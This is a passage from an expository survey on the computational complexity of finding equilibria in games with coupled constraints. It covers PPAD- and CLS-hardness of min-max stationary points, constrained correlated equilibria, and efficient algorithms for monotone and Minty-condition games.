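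Anagnostides and colleagues found a variant that starts directly from a symmetric game with table $R$. Let $S = \tfrac12(R + R^{\mathsf T})$ and $K = \tfrac12(R - R^{\mathsf T})$, and let player 1 receive

$$\tfrac12 x^{\mathsf T}Sx - \tfrac12 y^{\mathsf T}Sy + x^{\mathsf T}Ky$$

from player 2. The slopes of the two payoffs are $Sx + Ky$ for player 1 and $Sy + Kx$ for player 2. When $x = y$, both equal $Rx$, which lists what each action earns against $x$ in the symmetric game. Under the shared constraint that $x$ and $y$ differ by at most a small amount in each coordinate, the midpoint of any approximate stationary point is an approximate symmetric equilibrium. The proof takes about a page. It uses payoffs that are quadratic in both players' strategies, and an error that shrinks polynomially as the number of actions grows. The error cannot be a constant unless PPAD problems have faster methods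 than anyone expects, because two-player games with a constant error have a method that takes only slightly more than polynomial time.

The same payoffs also give a hardness result for games without coupled constraints. If the players exchange roles, the payment changes sign, so two players who start at the same point and follow the same deterministic rule will always choose the same strategies. Any stationary point they reach therefore has $x = y$, and such points are PPAD-hard to find. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no such rule reaches a stationary point in polynomial time in every game. This covers simultaneous gradient steps and several refinements of them, but not rules under which the players take turns. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether such a game has an approximate stationary point with $x$ far from $y$.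 The complexity of finding a stationary point of either kind remained an open question.

### Hardness without coupling

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settled this question in February 2026. It proved that stationary points are PPAD-hard to find even when each player may choose any point of $[0,1]^d$, whatever the other does. The payoff is smooth but not concave for either player, a circuit computes it, and the allowed error is inverse polynomial in $d$.

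Without a constraint, nothing keeps $x$ close to $y$, because in a zero-sum game any payoff that rewards one player for staying close rewards the other for moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni get round this by encoding information in the distance between $x$ and $y$. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem in which one must assign each node of a circuit the value 0, 1 or "undetermined" so that every gate works correctly. The circuit may contain loops, so one cannot simply compute the values in order. For each node, the game has a block of variables for player 1 and a matching block for player 2. The node has value 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close.

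A smooth function $s_q$ computes the correct value of node $q$ from the distances at the nodes that feed into it. The payoff contains the term $s_q H_q$, where $H_q$ has the form $F(x) \cdot (x-y)$ for a linear variational inequality that is PPAD-hard. Suppose that $s_q = 1$ and only this term matters. Then $x$ and $y$ are either far apart at node $q$, as they should be, or close together, in which case they give a solution of the variational inequality by the earlier argument. So every stationary point gives a solution to one of two PPAD-hard problems, the circuit or the inequality.

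In reality other terms matter too. Node $q$ also feeds into further gates, so the players can influence those gates by changing the distance at $q$. This adds an unwanted incentive of the form $2\theta_q(x-y)$ to both players' slopes, where $\theta_q$ is unknown in advance. The proof makes $n$ copies of the variables at each node and adds to the payoff a term

$$M_i\, |x_i - y_i|^2$$

for copy $i$, where the numbers $M_1, \dots, M_n$ are evenly spaced on both sides of zero. The total incentive in copy $i$ is then $2(M_i + \theta_q)(x_i - y_i)$. If some $M_i$ is close to $-\theta_q$, the unwanted incentive nearly cancels in that copy.

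For this to work, $\theta_q$ must lie within the range of the $M_i$, but adding copies could also make $\theta_q$ larger. A squared distance in the zero-sum payoff limits this growth. One player wants more distance and the other wants less, so the first moves away and the second follows until both reach the same end of the interval and the distance is zero. The term $H_q$ can keep them apart only by a distance proportional to $1/|M_i + \theta_q|$. Summed over evenly spaced $M_i$, these distances grow only like $\log n$, and so does $\theta_q$. The range of the $M_i$ grows like $n$, so for large $n$ it contains $\theta_q$, and many copies nearly cancel the incentive. When $s_q = 0$, only the squared distances remain, and they bring the two blocks together, as a node with value 0 requires.

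*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) complements this theorem with a lower bound for methods that only evaluate the payoff and its slopes. On the same domain, $[0,1]^d$ for each player, these methods need a number of evaluations exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ or in $d$. Like the earlier bound for coupled constraints, this one holds whether or not PPAD problems are easy.

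### Quadratic payoffs and few variables

Two groups showed independently in June 2026 that the problem remains hard with simpler payoffs than those used in these two results. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials on $[0,1]^d$, again with an inverse-polynomial error, even when the polynomials have no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) also proves hardness for quadratic payoffs without squared terms.

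Both proofs first produce polynomials of degree 3 and then reduce the degree to 2. This reduction cannot preserve exact solutions, because a quadratic payoff always has a rational stationary point while some cubic payoffs have only irrational ones. Anagnostides and colleagues approximate $t^3$ on $[0,1]$ by the highest of many tangent lines $T_p$. They write this as the sum $\sum_p \zeta_p T_p(t)$, where the new variables $\zeta_p$ are nonnegative, add up to 1 and select the tangent. Each tangent is linear in $t$, so the sum is quadratic in $t$ and the $\zeta_p$ together.

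A polynomial without squares is linear in each variable. If we give every variable its own player, and put player 1's variables in one team and player 2's in another, the stationary points become the Nash equilibria of an ordinary game. Members of a team have the same payoff but cannot change their strategies together. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two teams of two players. With one player on each side, a linear program finds an equilibrium. With a team of two or more against a single opponent, the problem is complete for CLS, a class inside PPAD, when the allowed error may be exponentially small.

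CLS consists of the problems in both PPAD and PLS. PLS is the class of search problems that can be solved by improving a score step by step until no step improves it. One complete problem for CLS is End-of-a-Line with a counter that rises along every path. Hardness for CLS is weaker evidence of difficulty than hardness for PPAD, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for all of CLS either.

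Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that finding a stationary point of a smooth payoff is CLS-hard even in the smallest case, where each player chooses a single number in $[0,1]$. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction does not cover this case because it needs many variables. If the payoff has bounded slopes and curvature, one can search a grid of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ points, so the problem is hard only when $\varepsilon$ is very small and the input gives it in digits. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that any deterministic method that only evaluates the payoff and its slopes needs on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ evaluations, which rules out methods like bisection that would need only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

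### When the constraint is responsible

Whether a coupled constraint makes a zero-sum game harder depends on the payoffs. The table shows how hard it is to find an approximate stationary point when the feasible sets are convex.

| Payoffs | Fixed strategy sets | Shared constraint | Player-specific constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in each player's own strategy | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard, constant error |
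| Linear for one player, not concave for the other | Time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ | PPAD-hard, constant error | PPAD-hard, constant error |
| Not concave for either player | PPAD-hard, inverse-polynomial error | PPAD-hard, constant error | PPAD-hard, constant error |

In the first two rows, the problem is hard only because of the coupling. With linear payoffs, hardness requires a constraint that binds only one player. If one player's payoff is not concave, a shared constraint is enough. The 2020 theorem belongs partly to the second row, because its lower bounds already hold when the payoff is linear for one player, as Anagnostides and colleagues observed in 2025. Several methods solve that case efficiently once the coupled constraint is removed, so no refinement of the 2020 proof could have settled the problem without coupling.

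In the last row, removing the coupling does not make the problem tractable. Replacing a shared limit with fixed individual quotas gives a designer a fast method if at least one side's payoff is concave, but not in general if neither is. The coupling may still affect how large an error keeps the problem hard, because the hardness proofs without it work only for an error that shrinks as the game grows. Anagnostides and colleagues list the constant-error case as open for teams with a constant number of players.

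## Correlated strategies under coupled constraints

The hardness results so far concern players who randomize independently. If a mediator can coordinate their choices, an equilibrium of an ordinary finite game is easy to compute. Coupled constraints largely remove this advantage.

### Equilibria with a mediator

A mediator draws an action profile from a probability distribution $z$ that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player her action in it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can raise her expected payoff by departing from her recommendations while the others follow theirs. Robert Aumann introduced this concept in 1974.

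Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with the game of chicken in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*. Two players each choose to be peaceful or aggressive. If both are peaceful, each gets 8. If only one is aggressive, she gets 10 and the other gets 3. If both are aggressive, each gets 0. When they randomize independently in equilibrium, each expects 6. Suppose instead that the mediator recommends one of the three profiles other than mutual aggression, each with probability $1/3$. A player who hears "peaceful" knows that the other is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, so she expects 5.5 if she obeys and 5 if she doesn't. A player who hears "aggressive" knows that the other will be peaceful, so she gets 10 if she obeys and 8 if she doesn't. Both therefore obey, and each expects 7.

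In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to deviate before she hears her recommendation. For example, suppose a mediator in rock, paper, scissors recommends the same random action to both players. A player who ignores the mediator and always plays rock still breaks even on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that paper would win.

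For a correlated equilibrium, the condition that player $i$ does not replace a recommended action $a_i$ by another action $b$ is

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} z(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

The condition is linear in the probabilities $z(a)$, so the correlated equilibria form a convex polytope. A linear program can find one, or even the one with the highest total payoff. In chicken, the latter gives each player $50/7$, or about 7.14. For a Nash equilibrium, $z$ must also be a product of independent distributions, which is not a linear constraint.

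The linear program needs a finite table of payoffs. For concave games with continuous strategies, *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) notes that earlier methods run in polynomial time only if the permitted error is a fixed constant.

### Limits on expected costs

*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) adds costs to this model. Each action profile gives every player one or more costs, and each of her expected costs must be at most 0. For instance, a bidder in repeated auctions may have to keep her average spending within a budget, and her spending depends on everyone's bids.

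A deviation $\phi$ assigns to each recommendation a probability distribution over the player's actions. If recommendations are drawn from a distribution $z$ over action profiles, and one player uses $\phi$ while the others obey, the resulting distribution over profiles is $\phi \circ z$. The deviation is safe if that player's own expected costs under $\phi \circ z$ are at most 0. A constrained correlated equilibrium is a distribution $z$ that satisfies every player's constraints and under which no safe deviation is profitable. The coarse version considers only deviations that ignore the recommendation.

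A deviation may violate the other players' constraints, so these constraints are player-specific. Deviations must also include random ones. In an ordinary game it is enough to check deterministic deviations, but here a player whose constraint rules out switching actions every time may still be able to switch half the time.

### Why an average of equilibria can fail

In an example from Bernasconi and colleagues, here retold as a market, player 1 decides whether the market is open and gets nothing either way. Player 2 decides whether to trade, and earns 1 if she trades while the market is open. The costs are:

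- 1 if she trades in an open market;
- $-1/2$ if she stays out of an open market;
- $-1$ if the market is closed, whatever she does.

If the market is always open, player 2 can trade with probability at most $1/3$, since $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 - \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0$. It is an equilibrium for the market to be always open and for her to trade with probability $1/3$. In another equilibrium, the market is always closed and she never trades, because she then has nothing to gain.

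Suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between these two equilibria. Player 2 then trades in an open market with probability $1/6$. The closed market saves her $1/2$ on average, which is enough to pay for trading whenever the market is open. If she always trades, her expected cost is 0 and her payoff rises from $1/6$ to $1/2$. She had no such deviation in either equilibrium alone, because always trading was unaffordable in the open market and did not raise her payoff in the closed one. The average of the two equilibria is therefore not an equilibrium.

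The condition that a given deviation is not profitable is still linear in $z$. Convexity fails because the set of safe deviations changes with $z$.

In games without constraints, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if all players use learning rules that leave them with little regret about past choices. Once there are constraints, however, an average of equilibria may not be an equilibrium. Bernasconi and colleagues raise this objection to a 2022 algorithm by Ziyi Chen and colleagues, which guarantees the equilibrium conditions only on average over several distributions. A fair coin toss between the two market equilibria meets that guarantee, but player 2 can gain $1/3$ by deviating from the average distribution.

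### When an equilibrium exists

Bernasconi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under strict feasibility. This condition requires a fixed $\rho > 0$ such that, for every $z$, every player and each of her costs, the player has a safe deviation that brings that cost down to $-\rho$ or less.

The proof needs no correlation, because a generalized Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies is also a constrained correlated equilibrium. If the players randomize independently, a recommendation gives a player no information about the others, and any deviation amounts to choosing a different mixed strategy. Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz had proved in 2000 that such a Nash equilibrium exists under strict feasibility. Its existence also follows from the convex version of Debreu's theorem, because expected costs are linear in a player's own probabilities and the margin $\rho$ makes the feasible response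 sets lower semicontinuous.

A correlated equilibrium may not exist even if each player always has a safe deviation. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 wants to play 1, but her constraint is that both never play 1 together. She can always satisfy it by playing 0. Player 2 has no constraint and wants to match player 1. Under player 1's constraint, player 2 never matches by playing 1, so he would rather always play 0. But then player 1 can safely play 1 every time, and player 2 would switch to 1. The game therefore has no correlated equilibrium, not even a coarse one.

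As with linear constraints, relaxing the cost limits by a small slack $\nu > 0$ restores existence, because every previously safe deviation then has a margin of $\nu$. In the example, one equilibrium has player 1 playing 1 with probability $1/2$ and player 2 independently playing 1 with probability $2\nu$.

Boufous and colleagues replace strict feasibility with a condition on a shared constraint. A single set $C$ contains the allowed distributions over profiles, and a deviation counts only if the resulting distribution stays in $C$. They prove that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists if $C$ is nonempty, compact and convex. Without convexity, one may not exist. For example, if $C$ consists of the distributions that put all probability on a single profile, a game without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium has no constrained correlated equilibrium.

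In 2025 Bernasconi and colleagues credited this result with removing the need for strict feasibility, but the result does not cover player-specific costs and considers only deterministic deviations. In chicken, suppose the expected total payoff must be at least 12. Let the mediator recommend peace to both players with probability $3/4$, and aggression to only one of them with probability $1/8$ each way. Each player then expects 7.625, and no correlated equilibrium of the ordinary game gives both players that much. A player would gain by always being aggressive, but the expected total would fall to 11.375, which the constraint forbids. If she could randomize, she could gain by deviating to aggression only some of the time, keeping the expected total above 12.

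The proof in the 2023 preprint also has a gap. It applies Brouwer's theorem to a function that shifts probability towards profitable allowed deviations, and treats this function as continuous. But the function can jump, because an arbitrarily small change in the strategies can rule out a deviation. Suppose the example with 0 and 1 has the shared constraint that the players never both play 1. When both always play 0, player 1 may switch to 1, but not if player 2 plays 1 with any positive probability. The function jumps there, although this game does have an equilibrium, in which player 1 plays 1 and player 2 plays 0.

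### Finding the best equilibrium

With expected-cost constraints, it is NP-hard to find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Bernasconi and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for any constant $\alpha > 0$, it is NP-hard even to find an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is at least $\alpha$ times that of the best exact equilibrium. This holds for two players and an error of $(\alpha/s)^2$, where $s$ is the number of actions.

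The proof uses the problem of finding a large independent set, a set of nodes in a graph no two of which are neighbours. To achieve a high total payoff, the mediator must keep player 1 at a particular action, and the recommendations to player 2 encode a set of nodes. Player 1 would gain by switching to the action for a node $v$ in the set. The switch has cost 1 when player 2 plays $v$ and cost $-1$ when player 2 plays a neighbour of $v$. If the set contains no neighbour of $v$, player 1's expected cost is positive, so the switch is unsafe. If it contains one, the costs cancel and she switches. A large independent set therefore gives an equilibrium with a high total payoff, and the proof shows that without one, no approximate equilibrium has a total payoff close to that.

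The same paper gives an algorithm based on shadow prices. Let $\eta$ list a nonnegative price for each of player $i$'s costs $c_i$. The most she can earn by a safe deviation is

$$\min_{\eta \ge 0}\ \max_{\phi}\ \big[u_i(\phi \circ z) - \eta \cdot c_i(\phi \circ z)\big],$$

where $\phi$ now ranges over all deviations, safe or not. For fixed prices, the condition that $u_i(z)$ is at least the inner maximum is linear in $z$. The set of equilibria is thus a union of convex sets, one for each choice of prices. In the market example, player 2's shadow price is $2/3$ when the market is always open and 0 when it is always closed, so the two equilibria belong to different sets.

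Strict feasibility implies that the prices need not sum to more than $1/\rho$. The algorithm tries all prices on a grid, solves a linear program for each choice, and keeps the best result. It returns an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is at least that of any exact equilibrium. For a fixed number of players, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$ if the number of constraints is also fixed. With many constraints but constant $\varepsilon$ and margin $\rho$, it is quasi-polynomial, about $N^{\log s}$ for a game of size $N$. The margin must be constant because the exponent grows like $1/\rho^2$.

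The difficulty disappears if a player's costs depend only on her own action and she must decide on a deviation before hearing her recommendation. A constraint on such costs might limit how often she may use an expensive action. The same deviations are then safe at every $z$, so the set of equilibria is convex and a linear program finds the best one exactly. The players can also learn an equilibrium without a central computer, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds.

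### Finding any equilibrium

The 2023 paper left open whether one can find some approximate equilibrium, not necessarily a good one, in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. In 2025 Bernasconi and colleagues proved that this problem is PPAD-complete, even for coarse correlated equilibria. Every constrained correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one, so correlated equilibria are at least as hard to find. In their version of the problem, the constraints have a slack $\nu > 0$ and each player always has a safe deviation.

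A two-player example shows the idea. As in the copying construction for independent play, player 2 pays player 1 the amounts in a table $B$ and must use each action as often as player 1 does. This requirement can be written as constraints on expected costs. For each action, player 2 has a cost of 1 if only she plays it and $-1$ if only player 1 does, so her expected cost is her probability of playing it minus player 1's. A second cost with the opposite sign limits the difference in the other direction.

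The constraint fixes only how often each player uses each action (the marginal distributions), so the mediator may still correlate their actions. Let $h$ be the marginal distribution they have in common, and let $B(z)$ be player 1's expected payoff. Player 1 may ignore her recommendation and play any distribution $x'$. Player 2 may ignore hers and draw an action from $h$ on her own, which is safe because it leaves her marginal unchanged. Neither deviation may be profitable, so

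$$B(z) \ge (x')^{\mathsf T}Bh \quad \text{and} \quad -B(z) \ge -h^{\mathsf T}Bh.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $B(z)$, the only term that depends on the correlation, and leaves

$$h^{\mathsf T}Bh \ge (x')^{\mathsf T}Bh \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

So $h$ is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the symmetric game with table $B$, which is PPAD-hard to find.

In the ordinary game of hawk and dove, a mediator can achieve a correlated equilibrium by tossing a coin to decide which animal fights and which gives way. With the same mediator, player 2 would lose 1 on average in the zero-sum version with the copying constraint. She would lose only $1/2$ if she tossed a coin of her own, and she would still play hawk half the time. The only equilibrium has both players tossing independent coins.

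The full proof starts from a polymatrix game, where two players are neighbours if they play against each other. It replaces every player $i$ with a left copy and a right copy. The right copy of $i$ plays against the left copies of $i$'s neighbours and receives the payoff $i$ would get in the original game. The left copies lose these amounts, so the game between the left and right teams is zero-sum. Each left copy must match the marginal distribution of its right copy to within $\nu$, while the right copies have no constraints.

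Let $h_i$ be the marginal distribution of the right copy of $i$. Each left copy could ignore the mediator and draw from $h_i$, and each right copy could switch to any distribution. Adding the equilibrium conditions for these deviations over all the copies cancels the payoffs under $z$, because the teams' totals sum to zero. The right copies therefore could not gain in total, apart from a small error, by replacing each $h_i$ with another distribution $x_i$ while the opponents stayed at $h$. Setting $x_j = h_j$ for every player $j$ other than $i$ gives player $i$'s Nash condition in the original game.

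Without the constraints, linear programming can find an equilibrium of such a team game in polynomial time. The problem is hard in two cases:

- two players with many actions, when the permitted error is inverse polynomial in the size of the game;
- many players, even if each has only a constant number of actions and constraints, when the error and the slack are inversely proportional to the number of players.

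The proof of membership in PPAD again relies on players randomizing independently. Finding an approximate equilibrium in mixed strategies means solving a quasi-variational inequality with slightly relaxed linear constraints, and the solution is also a constrained correlated equilibrium.

For a constant error and a constant number of players there is a conditional lower bound. Suppose that End-of-a-Line takes exponential time. Aviad Rubinstein showed that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with $k$ actions each, to within some constant error, then takes at least

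$$k^{(\log k)^{1-o(1)}}$$

steps, where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $k$ grows. The reduction carries this bound over to constrained coarse correlated equilibria with a slack that is inverse polynomial in $k$. Bernasconi and colleagues conclude in 2025 that the quasi-polynomial algorithm from 2023 is essentially optimal. The match is not complete, however. In the games that give the lower bound, the margin $\rho$ is no larger than the slack and so shrinks as $k$ grows, whereas the algorithm is quasi-polynomial only for a constant margin.

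## Games in which an equilibrium can be computed efficiently

Although the slopes of the payoffs give little information about where an equilibrium lies in the hard games of the last two sections, in many other games they reliably point towards one, and an algorithm can follow them.

### Monotone games

As before, let $F(x)$ list the slopes of all players' payoffs with the signs reversed. $F$ is monotone if $(F(x) - F(y)) \cdot (x - y) \ge 0$ for all $x$ and $y$ in the set $C$ of allowed profiles. Apart from allowing equality, this is Rosen's uniqueness condition with equal weights. For the two tenants who share an internet line, the product is $2|x-y|^2$. Their game is therefore strongly monotone, which means that the product is at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between $x$ and $y$.

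Suppose the shared constraint is jointly convex and $x^*$ is a variational equilibrium. For every $y$ in $C$, monotonicity gives

$$F(y) \cdot (y - x^*) \ge F(x^*) \cdot (y - x^*) \ge 0.$$

Evaluating $F$ at a single profile $y$ therefore identifies a half-space that contains every variational equilibrium, so an algorithm can discard everything outside it. The ellipsoid method repeats this step a number of times polynomial in the number of variables and the digits of precision. If $F$ is not monotone, the discarded region may contain the only variational equilibrium.

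The second inequality treats $y$ as an alternative to $x^*$, which is valid because every profile in $C$ is an alternative in the variational inequality. Under player-specific constraints, $y$ may not be an allowed deviation from $x^*$, so the argument fails. This is how the copying constraint could make a game with linear payoffs hard.

A simpler method is to run Rosen's adjustment process in separate steps, projecting the result back onto $C$ after each one. Let the tenants start at $(1,0)$ with step size $1/4$. Their slopes are 0 and 2, so the step leads to $(1, 0.5)$. This exceeds the capacity by $0.5$, and the projection takes $0.25$ from each tenant. The sequence is

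$$(1,\ 0) \to (0.75,\ 0.25) \to (0.625,\ 0.375) \to \dots \to (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

Each step halves the distance to the limit, so after 20 steps both numbers are within $10^{-6}$ of $1/2$. The starting point $(1,0)$ was already a generalized Nash equilibrium, but the method moved away from it because that equilibrium is not variational. The only possible limit from any start is $(1/2,1/2)$. As in the continuous process, reaching another equilibrium requires changing the weights.

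Projected gradient steps can fail to reach an equilibrium in games that are monotone but not strongly monotone. Let players 1 and 2 choose $x$ and $y$ from $[-1,1]$, with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, but each step of size $1/4$ increases the distance from it by about 3 per cent until the players reach the edge of the square. The extragradient method takes a trial step, returns to the starting point, and takes its actual step using the slopes at the trial point. With the same step size, it reduces the distance by about 3 per cent per step. G. M. Korpelevich proved in 1976 that the method converges for every monotone variational inequality (recounted in Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*).

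### The Minty condition

The half-space argument does not need full monotonicity. It is enough that some profile $x^*$ in $C$ satisfies

$$F(y) \cdot (y - x^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } y \in C.$$

This is the Minty condition. It means that if all players move slightly from $y$ towards $x^*$, the first-order gains from their own moves add up to at least zero. When $F$ is continuous, such an $x^*$ also solves the ordinary variational inequality. Take any $z$ in $C$ and let $y = x^* + t(z - x^*)$ for a small $t > 0$. Dividing the condition by $t$ gives $F(y) \cdot (z - x^*) \ge 0$. As $t$ goes to 0, $F(y)$ converges to $F(x^*)$, so $F(x^*) \cdot (z - x^*) \ge 0$.

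Consider again the game in which each player's best response is twice the other's number, or 1 if that is smaller. It has two equilibria, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and is not monotone. With $F(y) = (y_1 - 2y_2,\ y_2 - 2y_1)$ and $x^* = (1,1)$, the left side of the Minty condition equals

$$(y_1-y_2)^2 + y_1(1-y_2) + y_2(1-y_1),$$

which is never negative on the unit square. So $(1,1)$ satisfies the condition, while $(0,0)$ does not.

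The solutions of the variational inequality need not form a convex set, so Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues use the ellipsoid method to search for a Minty solution instead. The Minty solutions do form a convex set but are hard to recognise, so the search stops as soon as the centre of the ellipsoid approximately solves the variational inequality, which an algorithm can check by solving a linear optimization problem. In the example, the search would also stop at $(0,0)$.

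The Minty solutions may consist of a single point, so a search could shrink the ellipsoid indefinitely without its centre ever becoming an approximate solution. Anagnostides and colleagues give a numerical example in which the usual ellipsoid method fails. Their remedy resembles the extragradient method. From the centre $a$, take a step of size $1/(2L)$ and project onto $C$ to get a trial point $\tilde a$, where $L$ bounds how fast $F$ changes. For every Minty solution $x^*$,

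$$F(\tilde a) \cdot (a - x^*) \ge L\,|a - \tilde a|^2.$$

If $a$ is not an $\varepsilon$-approximate solution, then $|a - \tilde a|$ is at least proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the cut based on $F(\tilde a)$ separates $a$ from all Minty solutions with a margin of order $\varepsilon^2$. Every cut therefore keeps a small region around each Minty solution, and the ellipsoid cannot shrink below a certain volume. The search ends after a number of steps polynomial in the number of variables and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Earlier methods either needed a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, which is exponential in the number of digits of accuracy, or made stronger assumptions.

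Deciding whether the Minty condition holds is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a Boolean formula is unsatisfiable. One can still run the algorithm without knowing whether it holds. If the algorithm does not find an approximate solution, it returns a probability distribution over profiles $y$ under which the average of $F(y)\cdot(y-x)$ is negative for every $x$ in $C$, which proves that there is no Minty solution. The result also covers harmonic games with any number of players. In these games, such as rock, paper, scissors, the gains and losses from all possible deviations cancel out at every action profile.

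### Rosen's diagonally strictly concave games

Papadimitriou and colleagues left open the complexity of finding equilibria in games that satisfy Rosen's uniqueness condition, but suspected that the problem is in CLS. If the weights $r_i$ are part of the input, the algorithm above finds an approximate normalised equilibrium in polynomial time. To see this, let $G$ be $F$ with player $i$'s entries multiplied by $r_i$. Rosen's condition makes $G$ monotone, so the Minty condition holds and the algorithm can be applied to $G$. If the error in the variational inequality is $\varepsilon$, player $i$ can gain at most $\varepsilon/r_i$ by deviating.

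One can run the algorithm without first checking Rosen's condition. If it returns a distribution over profiles $y$ instead of a solution, let $\bar x$ be the mean of that distribution. Monotonicity would imply that the average of $G(y) \cdot (y - \bar x)$ is at least the average of $G(\bar x) \cdot (y - \bar x)$, which is zero. But the first average is negative, so $\bar x$ and at least one of the profiles $y$ violate Rosen's condition.

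This argument does not settle the case in which suitable weights exist but are unknown. Equal weights may not work, for example when the slopes of two players' payoffs are $2 - x_1 - 4x_2$ and $1 - x_2$. If the two strategies change by $a$ and $b$, Rosen's condition with equal weights requires $a^2 + 4ab + b^2$ to be positive, but it is $-3$ for $a = 2$ and $b = -1$. With weights 1 and 5, the expression becomes $(a+2b)^2 + b^2$, which is positive unless $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

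### A shared constraint that makes a game easier

A shared constraint can also make an equilibrium easier to compute. Suppose the payoffs are quadratic and concave in each player's own strategy, so that the slopes have the form $Ax + b$, and the shared constraint is $x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2 \le 1$. *On the Role of Geometry in Solving Variational Inequalities* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) shows that an algorithm can find an $\varepsilon$-approximate variational equilibrium in time polynomial in the input size and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, even if neither monotonicity nor the Minty condition holds.

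At a variational equilibrium, either all slopes are zero or the constraint binds and

$$Ax + b = \lambda x, \qquad |x| = 1,$$

for some $\lambda > 0$, which is twice the common shadow price. For a given $\lambda$, this is a system of linear equations for $x$. At a very high price, the solution lies close to zero. If the solution at $\lambda = 0$ lies outside the ball, some price in between puts it exactly on the boundary, and bisection finds such a price. (Values of $\lambda$ for which the equations do not have a unique solution need separate treatment.)

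If each $x_i$ is instead limited separately to $[-1, 1]$, the problem with the same kind of payoffs is PPAD-hard even for a constant error. If the squares in the shared constraint are replaced by $|x_i|^p$, for any fixed rational $p \ge 1$ other than 2, the problem is PPAD-complete for an inverse-polynomial error. Only squares have linear slopes, which keep the equations for $x$ linear. For the same reason, the problem is PPAD-complete even on the ball if the payoffs' slopes are quadratic in $x$.

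### Curved constraints and random payoffs

Projecting onto $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ takes one line of arithmetic, but projecting onto a set with many curved boundaries requires solving a separate optimization problem. The projection also involves all the players' strategies, so no player can compute it alone. An algorithm can instead adjust shadow prices along with the strategies, but players who communicate only with neighbours must then agree on a price for every constraint.

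Tatarenko and colleagues use a penalty instead. Write the constraints as $g_j(x) \le 0$, and let $\Psi(x)$ be the sum of a smooth convex penalty for each violation, such as half its square. In step $t$, each player moves to

$$x_i^{t+1} = P_{X_i}\big[x_i^t - \gamma \nabla_i \Psi(x^t) + \eta\varepsilon_t \nabla_i u_i(x^t)\big],$$

where $P_{X_i}$ projects onto her own strategy set and $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are constants. The weight $\varepsilon_t$ falls towards zero, so avoiding violations becomes ever more important relative to payoffs. If the ratio $\tau = \eta\varepsilon_t/\gamma$ stayed fixed, the two tenants would come to rest with a total use of $1 + \tau/(1+\tau)$. For $\tau = 0.1$ each uses about $0.545$, and as $\tau$ falls they approach $(1/2,1/2)$ from outside the allowed set.

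The theorem requires a strongly monotone game and convex constraints. If some profile satisfies all the constraints strictly, the squared distance to the variational equilibrium after $t$ steps is $O(1/t^{2/3})$. The bound improves to $O(1/t)$ when the constraints and strategy sets are linear. A version in which players know only their neighbours' estimates also achieves $O(1/t)$ if the strategy sets are bounded.

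In tests on 20 random games with 10 players, 30 variables and 500 nonlinear constraints, the method came closer to the equilibrium than two other methods in the same computing time. One of these solved a projection problem at every step, and the other worked with 530 variables because it included the shadow prices. The distributed version also outperformed an established method on games with 300 linear constraints. For that comparison, Tatarenko and colleagues sped up the established method by multiplying one of its step parameters by a million, which put the parameter outside the range in which the method is guaranteed to converge.

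Sometimes players can only sample their payoffs. Ride-hailing companies, for instance, may compete for an unknown number of customers under a shared cap on the average price in each area. In *Complexity guarantees for risk-neutral generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, Tao, Iannelli and colleagues (2025) periodically estimate the slopes of the payoffs from a large sample and use small samples in between. If the game is strongly monotone, the expected error shrinks by a constant factor each round. If it is only monotone, the method needs $O(\varepsilon^{-3})$ samples. The method approaches a variational equilibrium in both cases.

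### Potential games and the log barrier

A game can have a potential $\Phi$, a function that changes by as much as a player's payoff when she alone changes her strategy, without being monotone. For example, if two players choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ and both receive $x_1x_2$, then $\Phi = x_1x_2$ is concave in each number separately but not in both together.

Jordan and Kamgarpour give a method for potential games whose payoffs and shared constraints $c_j(x) \ge \alpha_j$ are concave in each player's own strategy, as in their existence theorem. Each player adds a barrier to her payoff,

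$$B_i(x) = u_i(x) + \eta \sum_j \log\big(c_j(x) - \alpha_j\big),$$

and all players simultaneously update

$$x_i \leftarrow P_{X_i}\big[x_i + \gamma \nabla_i B_i(x)\big].$$

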